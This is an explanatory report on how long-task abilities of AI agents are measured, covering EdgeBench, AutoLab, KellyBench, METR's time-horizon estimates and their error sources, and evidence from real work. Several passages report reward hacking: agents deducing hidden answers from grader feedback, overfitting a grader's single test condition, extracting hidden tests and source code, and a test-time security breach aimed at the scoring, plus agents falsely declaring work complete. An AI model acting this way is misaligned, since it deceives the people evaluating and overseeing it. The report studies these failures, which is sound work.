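Progress on a single task is much less smooth than the average. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, and its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved the best score. The largest jump came after the component scores showed that its estimates of the source's motion were the main weakness. The agent then concentrated on the mass calibration behind those estimates and left the rest of the program alone. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026),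 the company's summary for general readers, shows other runs in which scores rose steadily or stalled for hours before a breakthrough.

The researchers also compared how many points models released since September 2025 gained in two hours, using 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same. The gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and across the leading models it tended to double roughly every three months. A larger share of newer models' submissions improved the score, though newer models did not always submit more often.

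This agrees with METR's finding of rapid progress, but the two doubling times measure different quantities. A gain in points also cannot keep doubling on a scale that ends at 100, and an eightfold increase is easier when the starting gain is small. The result suggests that much of the weakness of late-2025 models on long tasks came from using feedback poorly.

Frequent feedback can help agents exploit the grader instead of solving the task. During development of a fluid dynamics task, one agent used the errors reported over more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers. Its lookup table scored a perfect 1.000, while the best solution based on physics scored 0.165. In a walking simulation, another agent scored 301.5 on the one starting condition that the grader used and about 12 on average over 100 others. The researchers revised or dropped the affected tasks, limited submissions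 and hid more of the test conditions. They say these measures do not stop every such attack, so some of the improvement over time may still come from learning about the grader.

### Agents that stop early

EdgeBench measures what an agent achieves when it has to keep working. When agents are free to stop, many do so long before their time is up. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Long-Horizon Scaling* using AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks with limits of two to 12 hours. In 66% of 665 runs, the agent ended the run itself, typically after about a third of the time allowed. Most of these agents declared the work complete, and agents checked the clock in only about one run in 10.

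On such a benchmark, the average score can level off because agents run out of ideas or because they stop working. The average rate of improvement is the share of agents still working multiplied by the rate among those agents. Between the early and late parts of the AutoLab runs, that share fell from 81% to 44%, and the overall rate fell from 79.7 to 9.1 points per full time budget. The rate among agents still working therefore fell from about 98 to 21. Zheng and colleagues attribute 28% of the overall decline to agents stopping.

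Models rank differently by points gained per hour allowed than by points gained per hour worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which typically used only 21% of their time, ranked sixth and seventh of seven models per hour allowed, but first and second per hour worked. Some of that advantage comes from stopping before progress slowed, but they still ranked first and third when the models were compared over the same early stretch, between 5% and 20% of the time limit.

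Agents missed chances to improve by stopping early. After one run ended, similar runs by the same model that continued gained another 4.8 points on average. Starting a new attempt whenever an agent quit, and keeping the better result, raised AutoLab scores by 4.4 points. Interrupting an agent early in its work and starting a fresh one instead lowered scores by 5.8 points, which fits EdgeBench's finding that accumulated work is valuable. A time horizon would not distinguish an agent that quit too soon from one that worked to the limit without success, because it would count both as failures.

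### KellyBench

EdgeBench agents can submit an idea and get a fairly precise score for it. In many kinds of work, feedback is much noisier. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under noisy feedback using football betting, where the result of a bet often doesn't reflect how sensible it was.

The agent starts with a sum of money, scaled to £100,000 in the published results, and bets on matches throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season. It has decades of match results, detailed player statistics and the bookmakers' odds, and it can write programs to predict matches. It must place at least one bet on each of 120 matchdays, and then it receives the results and new data. A season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls, so the agent also has to manage its context.

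The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to stake. If a winning bet returns a profit of $r$ pounds for each pound staked, and its probability of winning is $p$, the share of the money to stake is

$$f^*=\frac{rp-(1-p)}{r}$$

Suppose a bet pays £2 profit per pound and the agent's model estimates a 40% chance of winning. Under the formula, the agent should stake 10% of its money. If the true chance is 33%, the right stake is zero. A small error in prediction can lead to large losses, and a few matches are not enough to reveal the error. The score is the change in the logarithm of the agent's money, so halving the money lowers the score by as much as doubling it raises it.

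All five models in the main results lost money on average over five runs:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Even a competent agent could lose money, because betting markets are hard to beat and the odds include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%. But the rules allow penny bets, so an agent that recognised it had no advantage and staked a penny per matchday would have kept nearly all its money and beaten every model's average. One GPT-5.4 run switched to penny bets after reviewing its results.

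Some of the agents' failures had little to do with football. In eight of the 25 runs, the agent declared the task complete before the season ended. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote six final summaries as its balance fell from about £67,700 to £15,700. In another, the agent wrote a correct function for the Kelly formula but never managed to use it, and eventually bet 98% of its remaining money on one match by accident. In seven runs, the agent never updated its statistical model after the first fit, despite getting new data throughout.

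Runs that fully adapted to new results lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for those that never did. The stronger models adapted more often, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. Giving Opus 4.6 a library of research papers or the Claude Code scaffold did not help, though Grady and colleagues tested each in only three runs.

All the runs cover one season, so an unusual series of results could favour a particular strategy. The models may also remember results from that season. GPT-5.4 recalled the score of one match in its reasoning, then said it had to rely on its statistical model instead. The researchers plan a live version for when models start to do well. The five models date from early 2026, so their losses do not show how the stronger models released since would do.

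### Completion, progress and coherence

Good results on one kind of test do not guarantee good results on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified, two percentage points less than GPT-5.5, and made fast progress per hour of work on AutoLab, but it lost two thirds of its money on average on KellyBench. The benchmarks fall into groups based on what their scores measure. GDPval is in its own group because experts compare finished products.

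| What the score records | Benchmark | Length of a run | High score and date | What it adds to a time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail completion | SWE-bench Verified | Mostly short | 95.0%, June 2026 | A minimum standard for fixing software |
| Pass-or-fail completion | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Up to 8 hours | 67.2%, late 2026 | Cost and a wider range of technical work |
| Quality compared with an expert's work | GDPval | One finished product | About 71%, December 2025 | Work that a program cannot easily grade |
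| Score gained over time | EdgeBench | 12 hours or more | 51.3 out of 100, July 2026 | How much an agent gains from feedback and extra time |
| Coherence over many decisions | Vending-Bench 2 | A simulated year | About $5,500 from $500, November 2025 | Whether an agent can keep a business running |
| Coherence under noisy feedback | KellyBench | 120 matchdays | −7.9%, April 2026 | Whether an agent notices that its strategy is failing |

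## Sources of error in time-horizon estimates

METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on TH1.1. That figure depends on which tasks METR chose, how long it estimated they take people, which curve it fitted and which runs it counted as successes. In March 2026, METR repeated the analysis with other reasonable choices and found that most of them lowered the estimate. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to these choices. The model had the longest measured horizon at the time, and few tasks are long enough to show where its success rate drops below half.

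| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (METR's estimate) | 12 hours |
| A different draw of similar tasks | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Regularisation mistake left in | 14.5 hours |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Other reasonable curves | Down to about 8 hours |
| Public tasks left out | 7.2 hours |
| Correction for noise in human times | About 7.6 hours, very uncertain |

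The changes overlap, so their effects cannot just be added together. When METR both left out the public tasks and corrected for noise, it got 5 hours 20 minutes, right at the lower end of the published interval.

### Too few long tasks

In METR's analysis, the choice of tasks is the largest source of error. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people eight hours or more.

In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) put the usual margin of error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on TH1 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

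The shortage also affected shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that most of the frontier progress of 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where TH1 had only 14 tasks. Each task therefore accounts for about seven percentage points of a model's success rate in that range. If a model has an even chance of being able to do each task, that rate will typically be off by about 13 points through luck alone. METR's curve also uses shorter and longer tasks, which steadies the estimate, but replacing a few tasks can still shift it a lot. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed the task set.

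METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling tasks from its existing set, so the intervals account for chance in which tasks were selected but not for kinds of work missing from the set. METR also tends to write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. It tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but acknowledges that some selection bias may remain.

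### Noise in the human times

METR measured the noise in its human times by comparing people who had completed the same task. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, which METR inferred from the geometric mean of everyone's times. If one person takes six hours, the true length is probably between two and 18 hours. Averaging four completed attempts reduces the factor to about 1.6. METR's own estimates are noisier than a single attempt. When it checked them against people's later times, about 80% fell within a factor of four. Of the 31 longest tasks, 26 rely on such estimates.

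Errors in estimated task length do not cancel out at the top of the range. Suppose a task set has many four-hour tasks and only a few 12-hour tasks. Some of the four-hour tasks will be mislabelled as 12 hours long, and there are too few real 12-hour tasks for the opposite mistake to balance them. The tasks labelled "12 hours" will then be too easy on average, and a model that passes them will seem to have a longer horizon than it does. The same errors lower the estimated 80% horizon, which is more sensitive to hard tasks whose lengths are underestimated.

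The simpler of the two corrections METR tried was to count every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%, but some horizons remained above eight hours, which suggests that the long horizons were not due to a few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated.

The second correction, known as SIMEX, works backwards. METR couldn't remove the noise from its data, so it added more in simulations and measured how the horizon $h$ changed. It then fitted the curve

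$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)}=e^{b\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of added noise as a multiple of the noise already there, and $b$ is a number estimated from the simulations. Setting $\lambda$ to −1 gives an estimate of the horizon without noise. For Opus 4.6, the fitted curve implies that doubling the noise lengthened the horizon by more than half, so removing it shortens the horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. But individual simulations ranged from no change to an increase of 150%, and METR could not rule out any correction between zero and 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise made little difference to the 50% horizon.

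ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis found that leaving out failed human attempts biases the horizons in the other direction. It also found that including the random uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would matter much more. If the people METR timed were all slower, or all faster, than the intended experts by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of about 2.3.

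### Failures on very short tasks

Occasional failures on very short tasks flatten METR's curve, which also affects the estimate for 12-hour tasks. Because there are few very long tasks to constrain the other end, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

METR tested this by pretending that Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's record could only improve, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, from about 70 minutes to just over two hours. The curves below follow from those rounded horizons:

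| Human time | Success rate, actual results | Success rate, short failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 80% |
| 9 hours | 54% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |

The curves cross at about five and a half hours. The second curve predicts more success than the first on tasks shorter than that and less on longer ones, although the results on long tasks are the same in both cases.

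The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect. Regularisation is a standard technique that adds a penalty for extreme values, so that a model fitted to thin data does not follow every accident in it. METR's software had been maximising

$$C\,\ell(h,\beta)-\beta^2$$

where $\ell$ measures how well the curve fits the agent's results, $\beta$ is the slope and $C$ was 10. The second term penalised steep slopes, so every curve came out slightly too flat. On 3 March METR raised $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and that of Opus 4.6 by about 17%. The mistake had tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models while lengthening those of strong ones, so it would also have made progress look slightly faster than it was.

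METR tried other curves. One assumed that an agent has at least a 0.5% chance of failing any task, however easy. Others had thicker tails, used a common slope for all models or followed the data without a fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and two for the 80% horizon.

To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The common slope predicted best, so estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information. METR's figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 under this method. The 12-hour figure is therefore probably too high, at least for tasks like those in TH1.1.

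### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of human time that a task contains. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying isotope, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

$$p=2^{-t/h}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time of the task and $h$ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks completes 64% of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon:

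$$\frac{t_{80}}{h}=\frac{\log 0.8}{\log 0.5}\approx 0.32$$

Ord argued that a long task is a chain of subtasks that all have to go right, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. His curve fitted METR's March 2025 data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. Newer models fit it less well:

| Model | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
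| Half-life model (prediction) | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, TH1 | 25% |
| GPT-5, TH1 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1, corrected for noise | 17% |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord considered the difference small enough to be noise. METR's method accounts for part of the larger gap for Opus 4.6, because noisy human times and failures on short tasks both flatten the curve. Removing the failures on short tasks raises the share to about 22%, still well below a third.

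Later analyses used the Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task by raising $t/h$ in Ord's formula to a power $\kappa$. A $\kappa$ of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a lower value means the rate falls as the agent gets further. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates probably do decline during a task.

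Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish that an agent's failure rate declines as it works. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 16 hours. Across all tasks, the 50% horizon is about three hours and the 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, or 22% as long. The failure rate seems to decline because most of the long tasks the agent completes are those with the 16-hour half-life.

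If tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty, two runs of the same task will usually have the same result. An independent analysis that Zhao cites used this to separate differences in difficulty from changes in the failure rate during a task. It found that the failure rate in METR's data rises as a task goes on. This kind of analysis has to assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four experiments on two open models, using an artificial task with checkable steps. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared, every time. The assumption may hold better on METR's tasks, but pass-or-fail results at the end of a task are not enough to check it.

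The choice between curves hardly affects how the models rank. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both kinds of curve to a set of mathematical programming puzzles. Both produced similar horizons and much the same ranking of models.

Estimates of high-reliability horizons depend heavily on the choice of curve. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes on Ord's curve and about 20 seconds on METR's. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

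### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

In an October 2026 reanalysis of 26 models' results on TH1.1, Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty for AI hardly increases as human completion time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from these results, then related difficulty to human time with a spline, a smooth curve whose slope can change to fit the data.

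The new method substantially changed the horizon estimates for six models, mostly from the GPT-4 period, that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly identical.

Nguyen and Fithian compared their two models with a version of METR's method by predicting results on held-out task families. Both models were more accurate on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from the middle of the range, and for most individual models the difference was too small to be certain.

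They also found that repeated runs add less information than METR's method assumes. If an agent's runs on the same task were independent, all of them should have had the same result in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. METR therefore learns much less from running one task six times than from running six different tasks once each, and more runs cannot make up for a shortage of long tasks.

Item response theory also gives each model an ability score with no unit of time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its estimates in hours are wrong. The match depends on difficulty rising fairly steadily with task length over most of the range. Beyond 30 hours, where TH1.1 has no tasks, difficulty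 could flatten again or rise more steeply, and a straight-line fit would not show this. TH2 includes much longer tasks, so its horizons need the same check.

### Reward hacking

METR's reviewers count confirmed reward hacking as failure, and this rule can determine a model's horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR detected more reward hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in ReAct, a simple scaffold. The agent sometimes used intermediate submissions to uncover hidden tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer.

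METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted these runs as failures. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 16 hours, the upper limit of the range METR considers reliable. Counting them as failures is sensible because the agent did not do the work, but it can understate ability if the agent could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Reward hacking that the reviewers miss inflates the estimate. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents were involved in a security breach during a test, and that their actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

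Two models may therefore have the same horizon even though one failed the tasks outright and the other tried to get around them, and a user would want to know which model did which.

### Public tasks and contamination

A model can also do well because it saw a task or its solution during training, which researchers call contamination. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, including 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

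Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On the four RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass, it succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. METR counts each of these tasks as eight hours long, so they have a large effect at the long end of the range, where METR has little other evidence.

METR thought the scores were probably legitimate, although this pattern could be a sign of contamination. Anthropic said it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Those tasks ask the agent to optimise something, such as a program's speed, and Opus 4.6 is especially good at that kind of work elsewhere too. If METR is right, a handful of tasks that suited Opus 4.6 accounted for nearly five hours of its time horizon.

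Keeping tasks private protects only against training on those exact tasks. A company that trains a model on thousands of similar tasks, with similar graders, can raise the model's score without seeing METR's tasks. Some of that gain is real ability, but some may be familiarity with the format, and the time-horizon estimate does not separate the two.

### Scaffolds, token limits and computers

In January 2026, METR moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks in both, which gives a rough idea of how much the evaluation software affects the results.

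| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

The changes go in both directions. In a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, so they were probably somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. But on the TH1.1 tasks, each of the three models that METR ran in both Vivaria and Inspect had almost the same horizon in the two, such as 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect for o3. A difference of a third between two models could therefore come from the software or from chance.

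Token limits can also lower a time-horizon estimate. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, but a budget that is large enough for one model may be too small for another that reasons at greater length. Time limits can have a similar effect, as the rising scores on EdgeBench suggest.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the resources of the test machines alone changed Terminal-Bench scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models. If a machine has too little memory, a correct program can crash during testing and be counted as the agent's failure. Anthropic did not measure the effect on time horizons, but METR's tasks also require agents to run programs, so they have the same weakness.

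### Which comparisons hold up

The growth of time horizons over several years is much more certain than any single horizon estimate. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% even when the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also found nearly the same trend for 50% and 80% horizons.

An error that affects only the longest tasks matters more, especially when the doubling time is measured over a short period. The horizon doubled about 14.4 times between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.6's 12 hours. If the 12 hours should be eight, it doubled 13.8 times, and the average doubling time since 2019 rises by only 4%. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, however, the horizon doubled only about 1.8 times in six months. The same error would lower that to 1.2 and lengthen the doubling time from 3.4 months to about five.

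According to METR's January note, whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the long-run trend, but a consistent error in its estimates could mislead METR about how much progress accelerated in 2025, because people have timed few of the longest tasks.

Comparisons between models are most reliable when the gap is large. On TH1.1, GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes and Opus 4.6's was roughly 200 times longer, so none of the errors above is large enough to reverse their order. The 3.4-fold gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 is less certain, because using the private-task figure for Opus 4.6 and leaving GPT-5's unchanged shrinks it to about twofold. METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

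Forecasts of time horizons are less certain than the past trend. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to the TH1.1 results. The curves fit about equally well and were similar for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. Moss also found that the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a task of typical difficulty or to an average over easy and hard tasks. A forecast of when agents will reliably do a week's work therefore depends on both the growth curve and the definition of "reliably", and METR's data do not settle either choice.

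## Whether benchmark results carry over to real work

Even an exact time horizon would apply only to tasks like METR's. Benchmarks mainly provide evidence that agents can finish longer tasks than before. An employer considering agents also needs to know whether they do so reliably and whether an organisation gets more done by using them. Evidence on those two questions has to come from people's jobs, and much of it dates from 2026.

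### How test tasks differ from jobs

Someone attempting a METR task gets complete instructions, works alone and is done when a program accepts the result. In a company, similar work might begin with a colleague's complaint that a report looks wrong. The programmer then has to find out which report, decide whether the problem is worth fixing this week, remember why the code works as it does, and write a repair that colleagues will be willing to maintain. METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work for reasons like these.

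Prior knowledge makes a large difference to how long a task takes. In METR's small test on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, an agent that could do a task that takes a contractor two hours would be doing what a maintainer does in 7 to 24 minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* rated the longer tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as whether mistakes are hard to undo and whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks, even after accounting for length, but improved about as fast on them as on cleaner ones. No task had more than eight of the 16 features, so the comparison does not cover the messiest work.

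METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used existing benchmarks to extend the time-horizon measure to other fields. In mid-2025, horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an agent that can do a day's programming may still fail at a task from another job that takes a person a few minutes.

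### Code that passes the tests and code that people would use

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared algorithmic scoring, in which a program runs tests on an agent's code, with holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the work is good enough to use. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the projects' tests on 38% of them. METR's staff read the code and found that none of it was ready to merge into the project's main version. The problems included thin test coverage, formatting errors and poor code quality.

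METR estimated that each solution that passed the tests needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take for the whole task. A developer who could check the code quickly might therefore have saved time by using the agent, even though its holistic score was zero.

The study was small and used one model. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *METR Research Update* described that model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as notorious for ignoring what users want and gaming tests, and asked for a repeat with a newer model. But METR suggested a reason for the gap that would also apply to later models. Reinforcement learning often relies on automatic graders, so it may improve the qualities those graders check more than the ones they miss.

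METR followed this with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written solutions and decided whether they would merge them. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. This estimate adjusts for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human solutions they were shown that the projects had already merged.

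If the same share applied to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, maintainers would accept its solutions to about 39% of the issues straight away. That probably understates what the model could do in practice, because the agents in the study could not revise a solution after a review, as a human contributor can. The solutions also came from models of mid-2024 to late 2025.

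### Whether developers work faster

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks from their normal work, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

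The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. They knew their code unusually well and used tools that are now several generations old, so the trial doesn't measure current agents. But it showed that developers can believe AI is saving them time when it is slowing them down.

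METR suspected that automatic grading was part of the reason Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have a time horizon of about an hour while tools based on such models slowed people down. Developers have to read, correct and sometimes discard code that would pass a test, and benchmark scores don't include that time.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both margins of error included zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest a material speed-up, but that the method had become unreliable.

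METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw figures show. One reason is that some developers declined to take part, or withheld tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the total time, but if the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the study will find no saving.

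The other reason is that developers had begun to run agents on several tasks at once. If three agents work during the same hour, a developer might record an hour for each task, although only one hour has passed. METR has been exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. This analysis covers the work people choose to give to agents, but it lacks a randomly chosen group of tasks done without AI for comparison.

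### What happened to tasks delegated at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how often agents succeed at the work people give them, first in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and then in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The first two rows below show the November results, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows apply METR's success curve to those results, treating the tasks in each band as if they took 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

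| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success, tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success, tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are rough estimates because they extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it. Agents improved a lot in the first two rows, but even in October they needed help or failed on most tasks in both bands.

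According to the September report, an AI agent judges whether the work in each session succeeded, and OpenAI sorts the tasks by how long they would take a person. These times are estimates, whereas most of METR's times for shorter tasks were measured. The charts leave out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, as well as tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The Rundown AI notes that this second exclusion limits how broadly readers can interpret the results. If the November figures follow the same rule and a third of the sessions were uncertain, the success rate across all sessions could be anywhere from 31% to 64%, compared with the reported 46%, depending on how the uncertain sessions turned out.

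"Unassisted" is a strict standard because it excludes any task in which a human intervened. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, a 35% unassisted success rate would mean that over 70% of such tasks succeeded with or without help. Some interventions might correct serious mistakes. Others might be answers to reasonable questions or changes of plan, which METR tasks never require.

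The kind of task matters as much as its length. In November, OpenAI put agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for users. Udinmwen (2026) states in the headline material of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents fail 75% of the inference tasks. If the 25% counts only unassisted successes, as EconoTimes indicates, agents completed some of the other 75% with human help.

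Because success depends so much on the kind of task, changes in what researchers delegate can change the average even if the agents stay the same. The average is

$$R=\sum_k m_k s_k$$

where $m_k$ is the share of tasks of kind $k$ and $s_k$ is the success rate on that kind. Suppose researchers delegated only the two kinds above. If monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the average would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September report did find that monitoring was one of the fastest-growing uses, measured in tokens. But it also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. The estimated time bands control for part of this, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty. Giving every new model the same sample of past tasks would separate better agents from changes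 in delegation.

An agent can be useful well before it becomes reliable. If a task takes a person $T$ hours, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and briefing it and checking its work takes $r$ hours, delegating saves time on average when

$$r<pT$$

For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, the limit is 1 hour 23 minutes. This assumes the person notices every failure and then has to start over. An unnoticed failure can do harm that far outweighs the time saved, so a 46% success rate is more useful for work that is easy to check.

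OpenAI also said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is consistent with an unassisted success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, because an agent can complete some long tasks while failing many shorter ones.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

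The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that internal company data contradict the forecasts people make from benchmarks. Naam used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate their METR horizons. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon he derived from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one he derived from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

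These ratios compare each company's internal results with estimates for matching models. Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. That puts the internal 80% horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The table above uses a much cruder calculation, but its figure of 16 minutes is close to the OpenAI one.

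The benchmark estimates are less certain. Naam converted scores from one scale to another, and the longest 80% horizon METR had published by February was about 70 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.6. Press reports put the best models on TH2 at roughly 40 hours, probably at 50% reliability. If their 80% horizon were a tenth of that, as it was for Opus 4.6, it would be four hours, or 20 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. At 50% reliability, 40 hours is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October results. The ratio is uncertain, but the gap is large on any of these calculations.

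Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. The first is that the index may not be the best basis for estimating horizons. However, he also compared the internal data with the original *AI 2027* scenario and found even larger ratios, 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google. These ratios support his case against that forecast, though the scenario isn't independent evidence about what METR's tasks would show.

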